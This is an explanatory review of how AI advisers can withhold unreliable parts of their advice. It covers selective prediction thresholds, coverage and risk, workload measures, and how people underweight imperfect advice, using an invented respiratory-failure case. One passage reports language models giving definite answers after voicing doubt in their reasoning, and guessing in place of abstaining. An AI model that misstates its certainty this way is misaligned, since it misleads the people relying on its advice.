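# Partial and full AI advice: cognitive load and decision quality under time pressure

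## The choice between full, partial and no advice

AI systems advise people who make the final decision themselves, such as doctors choosing a treatment, savers choosing an investment, and security staff deciding whether to open a bag. Some parts of a system's output are usually more reliable than others. A designer who can estimate which parts are likely to be wrong can choose among three policies. Under full advice, the system shows everything, including the doubtful parts. Under partial advice, it shows only the parts that seem reliable. Under no advice, the person decides without any AI. The policies differ in how much mental effort and time the decision takes and how many mistakes the person makes, and these differences matter most when time is short.

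Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, define advice as communication about a future action that is meant to guide the person who will take it. They distinguish advisory AI from AI that acts by itself and from AI that acts unless a human overrides it. Full, partial and no advice are policies for advisory AI.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor has ninety seconds to decide how to treat a patient struggling for breath. Three causes are common: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways). Antibiotics treat pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that drain excess fluid) treat heart failure, and steroids treat COPD. The patient may have any combination of the three, or none, which makes eight possible answers. An AI reads the chest X-ray and laboratory results and scores each cause from 0 to 100,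 where anything above 50 means "likely". This patient's X-ray is blurred around the heart, so the heart failure score is unreliable, but the other two scores are reliable.

| Policy | Pneumonia | Heart failure | COPD | What the doctor must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full advice | 84 | 68 | 15 | Decide how far to believe each score, without knowing which is unreliable |
| Partial advice | 84 | "Score withheld" | 15 | Decide how far to believe two scores; judge heart failure alone |
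| No advice | none | none | none | Judge all three causes from the patient's file |

The patient and the scores are invented, but the task comes from a survey experiment with 259 clinicians, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). "Selective prediction" means showing a model's output only where it passes some test of reliability.

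### Whole or part, silent or announced

A system can withhold one component of its advice, as in the table, or the whole recommendation. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied the second kind. For each financial decision, participants saw either a complete recommendation or the line "No advice available." The doctor who receives two of the three scores has to combine them with her own judgement of the heart, so findings about whole recommendations may not apply to her.

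It also matters whether she is told that a score has been withheld. If the heart failure row disappeared without explanation, she might not notice, or she might assume that the tool does not cover heart failure or that the score was low. Announced withholding, usually called abstention, replaces the score with a message, such as "the model defers to you" in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people interpret a missing recommendation based on what they have heard about why the system gives no recommendation. The researchers therefore treat the explanation and the experience as a single thing. They tested versions of their instructions on 360 people before running the experiment.

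Withholding a score differs from giving no advice. A doctor who reads "Score withheld" knows that an AI assessed her patient and that its designers thought it better to hide the result. Simulations of selective prediction commonly assume that she will then judge the patient's heart exactly as she would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues ran their experiment to test that assumption.

### Reliance and the two kinds of error

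Over-reliance means following wrong advice. When the adviser is a machine, researchers also call this automation bias. Under-reliance means rejecting or underweighting correct advice. A false negative means missing a condition, and a false positive means acting on one that is absent.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can each cause both false positives and false negatives. Suppose the patient's heart is healthy. A doctor who believes the score of 68 and orders diuretics has over-relied on the AI, and the result is a false positive. If the blurred X-ray had instead produced a score of 20 for a patient whose heart was failing, the same trust would have caused a false negative. A doctor who under-relies might dismiss a correct 84 and leave pneumonia untreated, or overrule a correct 15 and prescribe steroids the patient doesn't need. Without advice, doctors have nothing to rely on, but they can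 still make both errors.

Researchers therefore report two rates besides accuracy. The false negative rate is the share of present conditions that people leave untreated, and the false positive rate is the share of absent conditions that they treat. Accuracy can stay the same while one rate rises and the other falls, and that change may matter to patients. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

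### Time pressure and cognitive load

A deadline creates time pressure only when the time available is short relative to the time the task requires. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) lists many definitions of mental workload, including one by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, which is the time a task requires divided by the time available. That ratio also works well as a definition of time pressure. If the doctor needs 120 seconds to judge three causes unaided and has 90, the ratio is 1.33, and she must hurry, skip something or settle for a worse answer. If she has ten minutes, the ratio is 0.2. The advice policies affect time pressure because each one changes the time required.

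Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands, but researchers agree on little beyond that. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload, and they complain that researchers use that term interchangeably with "cognitive load" although the two come from different disciplines. The most useful refinement comes from Hart and Staveland's 1988 chapter, *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, which treats workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. On this view, load depends on the person as well as the task, so reading the same blurred X-ray takes a first-year resident more effort than a cardiologist. It also follows that errors cannot be used as a measure of load. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* points out that people can keep up their performance under a heavier load by trying harder or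 changing strategy.

The NASA-TLX is the standard questionnaire for measuring workload. During a task or just after it, people rate six items: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (felt time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Each rating runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the original procedure, people also compare the items in all 15 possible pairs and pick the more relevant one in each. An item's weight is the number of times it is picked, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers now skip the weights and take a plain average. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

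Several weaknesses of the NASA-TLX matter for partial advice. People rate a whole task from memory with a single number, which mixes peak, average and total effort. If withholding a score makes two causes easy and one hard, the number may not change. Temporal demand is one of the six items, so a deadline can raise the score even when the thinking is no harder. People who believe they did badly may report more load for that reason. Hart also warns that the previous task affects the rating of the next, which is a problem for any experiment that mixes complete and incomplete advice. There is no agreed point at which load becomes too high, and a score of 80 does not mean a third more load than 60. People who only waited have scored 12 and 15. In a validation experiment, Babaei and colleagues found little evidence that the scale was sensitive to the differences that interface researchers care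 about.

Shorter ratings are quicker to collect but less precise. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians how difficult each case was, on a four-point scale from "Not at all difficult" to "Very difficult". Difficulty is closely related to effort, but a doctor can find a case hard and give it little thought. Wolczynski and colleagues asked three questions on a five-point scale, but only once after eight decisions, so the answers cannot show which of the eight was burdensome.

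Response time can be measured without self-report, but it is ambiguous. A doctor may answer slowly because of hard thinking or a wandering mind, and quickly because the case was easy or because they gave up and copied the score. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, a 2026 study of 498 people with optional help from a chatbot, used both a hidden timer and the NASA-TLX, because time taken may miss how effortful a task feels. A deadline makes response time even harder to interpret, since if every doctor uses the full ninety seconds, it cannot show who was struggling.

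In the remaining method, people do a second task alongside the main one, and researchers measure how well they do it. Performance on the second task drops as the main task leaves less capacity for it. This tracks load during the work, but according to *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, the second task disturbs the main one, adds load of its own, burdens people with less working memory more, and does not show which kind of load is being measured. Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021), in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*, adds that designs vary so much that studies are hard to compare.

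Whether a chatbot appears to add cognitive load can depend on how the load is measured. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read Java code with and without a chatbot, pressing a button whenever a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed, which it did every three to five seconds. With the chatbot, the students reacted 11.2% more slowly, but neither their NASA-TLX workload scores nor their answers to a single-question rating changed significantly. Their scores on a four-question quiz were almost identical (3.22 and 3.23). White and colleagues conclude that people do not notice the effort of managing an AI. That may be right, but the questionnaires could easily have missed a modest rise in felt effort. The reaction analysis used 8,048 button presses, while 20 students doing six tasks each could complete at most 120 questionnaires,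 and they filled these in after a quiz that they always took without the chatbot.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence on advice comes from one laboratory procedure, the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the person deciding. In Wolczynski and colleagues' version, participants read a financial problem, chose an option and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's message, which was either a recommendation with reasons or a notice that there was no recommendation. The problem then reappeared with their own answer filled in, and they could keep it or change it. When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how much weight a person gave the advice by how far their answer moved towards it.

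The procedure cannot measure the influence of advice when the judge already agrees with the adviser, because the judge's answer cannot move any closer to the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues avoided this problem by writing problems with two equally good options, so that the AI could always recommend the one the participant had not picked.

A more serious limitation is that judge-advisor experiments require everyone to work out an answer before seeing any advice. The doctor with ninety seconds might look at the scores first and never form a view of her own. These experiments cannot measure the effort that shortcut saves her or any harm to the patient.

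### Relief or extra work

There are two opposing expectations about how withholding AI advice affects the person deciding. One is that withholding bad advice spares people the effort of reading it, comparing it with their own view and accepting or rejecting it. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues, in which hospital radiologists in two of three departments found dealing with the AI's output so burdensome that they stopped using it in their final judgements.

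The other expectation is that withholding advice leaves the doctor to do the hardest part of the task alone. The blur that spoiled the AI's heart failure score is also on the X-ray she reads, so she gets no help with the finding where she needs it most, and has to puzzle over a notice as well. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite research showing that users mostly dislike it when chatbots refuse requests.

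Rough arithmetic shows where the two differ. Suppose the doctor needs 40 seconds to judge a cause unaided and 5 seconds to take in a notice that a score is missing. If she always forms her own view first and then spends 15 seconds reconciling it with the AI's score, each displayed score takes her 55 seconds. Full advice then takes 165 seconds, partial advice 155 and no advice 120. Withholding one score saves 10 seconds, but no advice is faster still, and none of the three fits into ninety seconds. Now suppose she reads each score in 10 seconds and uses it in place of her own judgement. Full advice takes 30 seconds, partial advice 65 and no advice 120, so withholding one score more than doubles the time she needs.

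The times in this example are made up, but in general, withholding a score saves time only if dealing with it would have taken longer than judging the cause without it and making sense of the notice. That depends on what people do with a score they half trust. The doctor who finished in 30 seconds accepted the score of 68 without questioning it, so if her patient's heart is healthy, he is now taking diuretics he does not need.

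## How a system chooses which parts of its advice to withhold

To withhold the doubtful parts of its advice, a system must estimate which parts are doubtful. Most research on this problem uses selective prediction. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may decline to classify. The model produces an output, such as "heart failure: likely", and the system estimates how likely that output is to be right. This estimate is usually called confidence. The system shows the output only if the confidence reaches a threshold.

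A model's score is easy to confuse with its confidence in that score. In the hospital example, a COPD score of 15 is a fairly confident "no" and a heart failure score of 68 is a hesitant "yes". The distance from 50 therefore indicates confidence, but only crudely, because a blurred X-ray could just as well have produced a heart failure score of 95. Designers can instead train a separate model to predict the first one's mistakes, or run the same model several times and check whether its answers agree.

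*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, points out that a system can keep a withheld output as a weaker candidate for an expert to handle separately.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a filter of this kind performs:

- coverage = outputs shown ÷ all outputs
- selective risk = wrong outputs shown ÷ outputs shown

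If κ(x) is the confidence for case x and τ is the threshold, coverage is P(κ(x) ≥ τ) and selective risk is P(output wrong | κ(x) ≥ τ). Researchers replace the error count with an average loss when some errors matter more than others.

Suppose an AI produces 100 component outputs, each a choice among several options, and 80 are right. A filter withholds 20 of them, 15 wrong and 5 right. Coverage, the share of outputs shown, is then 80%. Of the 80 shown, 75 are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 93.75%, and selective risk, the error rate among shown outputs, is 6.25%. The person still sees five wrong outputs, now among a higher share of right ones, and doesn't see five right outputs that would have helped.

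Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers. The middle filter in this invented table is the one just described.

| Threshold | Shown | Right, shown | Wrong, shown | Right, withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 79 | 11 | 1 | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 75 | 5 | 5 | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 31 | 2% |

The first tightening hides nine wrong outputs and one right one, while the last hides four more wrong outputs and 26 more right ones. A risk-coverage curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting selective risk against coverage. Researchers often compare systems by their risk at a fixed coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, does this at 80% and 90% coverage.

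The curve doesn't show how accurately a person judges the cases where advice is withheld. Raising the threshold improves her decisions only if she is more accurate than the AI on the outputs it newly hides. Suppose a doctor copies every output she sees and judges the rest herself. With full advice, she gets 80 right. With the threshold at 0.5, she gets 75 right from the outputs she sees, so she does better than with full advice if she gets more than five of the 20 withheld ones right. Raising the threshold to 0.9 hides 30 more outputs, and the AI was right on 26 of them, so she would have to get more than 26 of those 30 right to benefit from the change.

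Designers usually set the threshold on a separate batch of cases with known answers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Designers can cap the selective risk and show as much advice as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. The cap seems more natural for a tool that advises on treatment, while a minimum coverage suits a clinic whose staff can work out only so many answers unaided. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) calibrates thresholds to guarantee chosen levels of both risk and coverage. Such guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases, which may no longer be true after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine.

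The penalty for an error can also set the threshold. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and silence earns 0. If the system has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in 2026, uses this formula to score language models. However, the formula gives silence the same value every time, although silence is worth more when the user is a cardiologist rather than a first-year resident.

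### Three rules for withholding

A system can follow a confidence rule, withholding advice whenever its confidence is low. This is simple to apply because it needs no information about the user, but it ignores how well the user would do without the advice. A novice may have no better help than an AI that is 70% confident, while someone who is right 90% of the time may find even 80%-confident advice a nuisance.

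Under the comparison rule, the system withholds an output when the AI is more likely to be wrong than the person. Bondi and colleagues used a simple version on photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, where the task was to say whether an animal was present. They searched for the range of model scores in which people did better than the model, and gave people the images in that range. Individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate and the model 97.2%. Picking the better of the two answers for every image would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. The researchers handed over only 1% of the images because human labour was scarce. The model classified the rest by itself, so it was only partly an adviser.

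That version compares the AI with people in general, whereas *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) compares it with a particular person's answer to a particular case. Participants estimated the risk that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would reoffend or miss a court date. The researchers took 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people, marked whether an algorithm had come closer to the truth than the person had on each one, and trained a second model on those marks. In the new experiment, participants first gave their own estimate, and the second model then decided whether to show them the algorithm's.

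In the experiment, 1,096 participants each judged 50 defendants. The learned policy made the right choice about whether to advise 74.1% of the time, but never advising the same participants would have been right about 62.5% of the time. Participants still predicted better with the learned policy. They averaged 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect and large errors lower the score disproportionately, compared with 0.770 for people who always saw the algorithm's estimate and 0.719 for people who never did. Showing advice on randomly chosen cases gave 0.755, so advising less often does not help unless the system picks the right cases. A policy with access to the true outcomes reached 0.825.

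The mix of errors also changed. When Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as "high risk", the learned policy had a lower false positive rate than constant advice (22.9% against 38.0%) but a higher false negative rate (51.4% against 41.8%). A court might welcome fewer false positives even with more false negatives, but a hospital treating respiratory failure might not.

The benefit rule withholds advice unless the system expects it to improve the final decision by enough to justify the bother. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, start from the observation that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the person's own judgement, and that contradictions take time to resolve. Their method estimates the expected loss from contradictory advice as

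*a* × (loss if the AI's answer stands) + (1 − *a*) × (loss if the person's answer stands) + *c*

where *a* is the probability that this person will accept the advice, given how confident she and the AI are, and *c* is the cost of reconciling the two answers. The system shows the advice only if this total is lower than the expected loss from leaving her answer alone.

When the doctor and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let *q* be the probability that it is the AI, and let every error count as a loss of 1. If the doctor switches to the AI's answer, she goes from wrong to right with probability *q* and from right to wrong with probability 1 − *q*, an average gain of 2*q* − 1. She switches only with probability *a*, but considering the advice takes effort *c* either way, so the system should show its advice when *a*(2*q* − 1) is greater than *c*.

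The three rules can produce different results for the same output. In these invented cases, the confidence threshold is 75%, the AI and the doctor make mistakes independently, and *c* is 0.1, meaning that ten disagreements count as much as one wrong decision.

| | AI's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | Chance the AI is right when they disagree | Chance she accepts | Confidence rule | Comparison rule | Benefit rule |
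|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 80% | 90% | 31% | 50% | Show | Withhold | Withhold |
| New resident | 70% | 50% | 70% | 60% | Withhold | Show | Show |
| Stubborn doctor | 90% | 60% | 86% | 10% | Show | Show | Withhold |

Under the benefit rule, the system withholds corrections from a stubborn doctor because she would probably ignore them, even though she most needs correcting. This is sensible if the aim is to use her time well, but it is harder to defend to a patient whose doctor never saw a correct warning. A hospital might reasonably set *c* to zero for dangerous conditions, which the formula allows. Designers can also assign different losses to missed conditions and needless treatments.

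Both personalised rules need data about the user. Wolczynski and colleagues propose a trial period on risk-free cases, in which the system records each expert's answers, confidence and reactions to advice. They evaluated their method with simulated people built from data on human behaviour, and it added more value than advisers designed only for accuracy. Real experts may behave differently from the simulated ones. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that needs no separate trial period because it learns during use which kind of support helps each person. The researchers tested it with human participants.

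Noti and Chen's policy also takes time because it cannot run until the person has answered, and the same is true of the benefit rule as Wolczynski and colleagues wrote it. The doctor who needs 120 seconds to judge three causes but has only 90 would run out of time before the system could use either rule to choose what to show her. With a deadline that short, the system has to rely on confidence or on information it already has about her.

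### Labels, steps and claims

The hospital AI makes a separate prediction for each cause, so it can apply a threshold to each one. If a filter withholds 20% of outputs (80% coverage) independently for each of three labels, only 51% of patients (0.8³) would get a complete set of scores, and the doctor would have to fill in at least one score for the other 49%.

The filter in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues was unusually good, because the researchers built it from the known diagnoses. It withheld every wrong prediction and just enough right ones to make up about 11% of everything withheld. This was a reasonable way to isolate how clinicians respond to missing scores, but no working filter could match it. The predictions were of the yes-or-no kind, so a designer who could find a group of them that was 89% wrong without knowing the diagnoses would simply reverse them and be 89% right.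 A realistic filter on yes-or-no outputs therefore hides about one right answer for every wrong one, at best. (The 100-output example escapes this limit because knowing that one option is wrong does not reveal which of the others is right.)

Steps of a plan are harder to separate than labels. If an AI withholds the choice of drug, its advice on the dose makes no sense, so the filter must also remove whatever depends on the missing step. A plan also becomes less reliable with each added step. If each of five steps is 90% reliable given that the earlier ones are right, the whole plan is right only 59% of the time. There seems to be little research on showing people a plan with one step missing. *EARS* (2026) studies a related arrangement in which one specialised program within a larger AI system abstains, but its message goes to the rest of the system for coordination and need not reach a person.

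For a language model, the natural unit to withhold is a single claim. A system could split a draft answer into claims, estimate the reliability of each and delete the unreliable ones. However, readers can't see that something is missing unless the system marks the deletion. Deleting a claim can also change the meaning of the remaining text, for instance if the system removes a doubtful exception but keeps the general rule.

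Sometimes the right part to withhold is obvious. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. A model can explain the calculation, but it should not name a dose without knowing the dog's weight. The benchmark credits this kind of partial answer as an abstention, but it does the same for a bare "I don't know", so its scores don't measure how well models withhold one claim while keeping the rest.

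### How well language models know when to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises or missing details. Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made two models 24% less likely on average to abstain when they should, and they often gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, a filter might work better by estimating confidence from the model's internal states rather than from its written answer.

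The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and scores on factual recall have since risen a great deal. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version that the firm launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

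The published figures also give rough values for coverage and selective risk if partial answers count as unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, for a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 24%. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, for a coverage of about 63% and a selective risk of about 7%. Although it got fewer questions right, Gemini 4 Carbon would be the better adviser for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

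Accuracy scoring has given developers a reason to prefer models that guess, because it counts silence as failure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests a simple filter in which the model answers each question twice and stays silent if the answers conflict. On 4,326 factual questions, the filter lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a one-point penalty for each error, the filter raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52. The same experiment found strong overconfidence in all four frontier models tested. When told they would lose three or nine points per error, the models abstained more often, but each would still have scored higher by never answering.

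A system can also abstain more often without abstaining on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct answer among the options. When the correct answer was included, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average, so a filter that relies on this kind of abstention loses many useful outputs and catches few additional bad ones.

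An adviser's reason for abstaining also matters. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned to write "I don't know" both when a question has no answer and when it has one that the model can't give. A doctor would want to know which applies. If the X-ray is too blurred for anyone to read, she should order another test, but if the AI was trained on few patients like hers, she may be able to assess the heart well herself.

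### Why simulations treat a withheld output as no AI at all

Most evaluations of selective prediction simulate the use of a system that withholds some outputs, rather than testing people with one. Researchers collect human and AI answers to the same cases separately, then combine them by computer, using the person's unaided answer wherever the filter would have withheld the AI's. In the 100-output example, if people working alone get 60% of the 20 withheld cases right and copy the AI's answers to the other 80, 75 of which are right, the simulated total is 75 + 12 = 87 right answers.

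Assuming that people keep their own answer when advice is withheld lets researchers test any number of filters and thresholds on one set of recorded answers. A live experiment would need new participants, or at least new cases, for each. Some methods also build in this assumption. The formula by Wolczynski and colleagues treats withholding advice as mathematically the same as recommending the person's own answer. Noti and Chen's experiment had real participants, but whenever the policy withheld advice, their first estimate automatically became final, so they could not react to its absence.

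The recorded answers come from people who saw no notice and no scores for the other causes. They also had to divide their time among all the causes, while a doctor who sees two scores might spend most of her ninety seconds on the third cause. Her accuracy on the withheld part could therefore be higher or lower than theirs, which is why Bondi et al. and Jabbour et al. ran experiments with people. In the 100-output example, if her accuracy on that part fell from 60% to 40%, the total would drop from 87 to 83. Below 25%, she would do worse than by copying every AI output.

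## How people discount advice that may be wrong

Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that people copy every output they see. In experiments, people more often discount advice, giving it less than full weight because it may be wrong. Some discounting is sensible if, for example, the advice is wrong one time in five. To determine how much discounting is too much, researchers compare people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

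### The best weight for imperfect advice

When answers are numbers, the usual measure is

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. Suppose a doctor first estimates a patient's ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, at 40%. The AI estimates 60%, and she settles on 45%. She moved 5 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so her weight on the advice is 0.25.

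The best weight depends on how accurate she and the AI are. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, her average squared error is smallest with

best weight = σ²(human) ÷ (σ²(human) + σ²(AI))

where σ² is the variance of each one's errors. If her errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the AI's have one of 5, the best weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8, and she should have settled on 56%. With that weight, the standard deviation of her errors falls to 4.5 points, which is better than either of them manages alone. With a weight of 0.25, it is 7.6 points. She still gains from the advice, but she would gain more by copying it. In this example, copying beats any weight below 0.6.

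The formula changes if the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes, as they could when a blurred X-ray misleads both. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the AI's estimate in this example is exactly 1, because her own estimate adds nothing to it.

On a yes-or-no question, she can't go part of the way. Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time gives the answer "heart failure", and the doctor was 70% sure of the opposite before she saw it. If their errors are independent, the probability that the AI is right is

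(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should follow the AI here and overrule it only when she is more than 80% sure of her own answer. She will still be wrong in 37% of cases like this one when she does follow it. Researchers who identify over-reliance after the fact will count those errors as over-reliance, although she made the best choice available each time.

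### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall on a task that needs no expertise. In three experiments, 113 people played geologists sorting images of a speckled mineral into orange and blue strains. Each image was about 52% one colour and 48% the other. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid whose answer appeared for a second before the image. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time and learned after every image whether their own answer was right.

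The researchers scored people on sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well someone can tell the two strains apart regardless of any leaning towards one answer. It is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where a hit is answering "orange" to an orange image, a false alarm is answering "orange" to a blue one, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and 5 is almost perfect. If a person and an aid make independent errors, the best sensitivity they can reach together is

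√(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and unaided participants had about 2, so ideal teams of a person and the aid would have reached about 3.6. Participants using the aid reached about 2.6. They were right on about 84% of images alone and 90% with the aid, while ideal teams would have been right on about 96%. The aid alone was right on 93%, so participants would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

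Bartlett and McCarley also worked out what seven simple strategies would have achieved.

| Strategy | How the person uses the aid | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, with more weight on the better judge | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Ideal shift | Uses only the aid's colour, and demands less evidence for that colour by exactly the right amount | +0.69 |
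| Either one | Answers "orange" if she or the aid favours orange | +0.46 |
| Better judge | Always takes the answer of the more accurate of the two | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Coin toss | Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | −0.27 |

Participants beat only the coin toss. Equal weighting would have come within 0.08 of the optimum and requires no knowledge of who is better, so difficult arithmetic did not hold them back.

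The results came closest to probability matching, but the pattern of people's answers did not fit that strategy. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people rightly demanded less evidence for "orange" after the aid favoured orange, but lowered their demand only about half as far as they should have. The data fitted equally well with an account in which each person sides with the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and those shares range evenly from never to always. The researchers found such large differences between people implausible.

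In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". Participants knew that a higher number meant a more trustworthy answer, but they gained no more from the aid than people who saw only the colour. A rough rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and overruling it when it was low, would have helped. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the numbers to save effort. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, reports that people used the aid inefficiently with all five formats tested, including confidence ratings and verbal descriptions. This is a problem for full advice, because a confidence figure beside each output is the obvious way to warn people about the doubtful ones.

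*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than individuals combined their own judgements with an automated aid's.

People might fail to weight advice properly because they don't know how good the adviser is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with 89 people. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, rated their confidence, saw a computer adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Answers within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as right. The researchers built seven advisers for each participant from that participant's own record. One matched the participant in every respect. Of the others, one was 20 percentage points more accurate and one 20 points less, one was more confident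 and one less, and two differed in how well their confidence predicted their accuracy.

The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the ideal average weight for their advice was 0.5. Participants who had to learn about each adviser from feedback gave the advice a weight of 0.36. In a second experiment, participants saw their own accuracy and confidence beside the adviser's before they started, but this brought them no closer to the ideal overall, and they gave the advice a weight of 0.35.

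Participants gave better advisers more weight, but they adjusted for differences in accuracy only about a third as much as they should have. They also gave extra weight to advisers that were merely more confident. From one trial to the next, they paid much closer attention to changes in their own confidence than to changes in the adviser's.

Participants lost more by discounting advice when the adviser was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, the more accurate adviser raised their accuracy by 16 percentage points, but they still finished 6 points below the adviser and 12 below the ideal. With the adviser that matched them, they finished only 4 points below the ideal. The formula for the best weight explains the difference. When the two judges are equally good, giving the advice a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.5 increases the standard deviation of the errors by only 4%. When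 the adviser's errors are half the size of the person's, the best weight is 0.8, and using 0.36 increases the standard deviation by 49%.

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found the same pattern with aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People used the weakest aid almost ideally, because the ideal is to give it little weight, but they missed most of the benefit the best aids offered. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the research as a whole shows that people rely more on better aids, but that their reliance falls further below the ideal as the aids improve.

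Discounting limits what partial advice can achieve. A filter might raise the accuracy of the displayed outputs from 80% to 94%, but a person who barely increases the weight she gives them will miss part of the benefit, and some people will miss nearly all of it. In Zonca and colleagues' study, the third of participants who were worst at weighting advice gained 2 points or less from most advisers, while the best third gained 13 on average. Overconfident participants discounted advice more heavily than others.

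### What happens inside a decision

Air traffic controllers have to judge whether two aircraft will come too close to each other. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues used a simplified version of this task to study how people use advice when making decisions. The 24 participants, mostly students, each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft, with up to eight seconds for each pair. For half the pairs, an aid displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside the aircraft and was right 90% of the time.

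| | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the aid | 94% | 73% |
| Accuracy on matched pairs without it | 89% | 89% |
| Time for a correct answer with the aid | 2.08 s | 2.48 s |
| Time for a correct answer without it | 2.03 s | 2.02 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster. People who overruled wrong advice took almost half a second (23%) longer than they did without an aid. Participants who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (correlation 0.79).

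To explain these results, the researchers used an evidence-accumulation model, which represents a quick decision as a race between two counters, one for each answer. Evidence raises the counters, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. Advice could affect the race by speeding up the counter for the recommended answer (excitation), slowing down the other counter (inhibition), or changing the thresholds.

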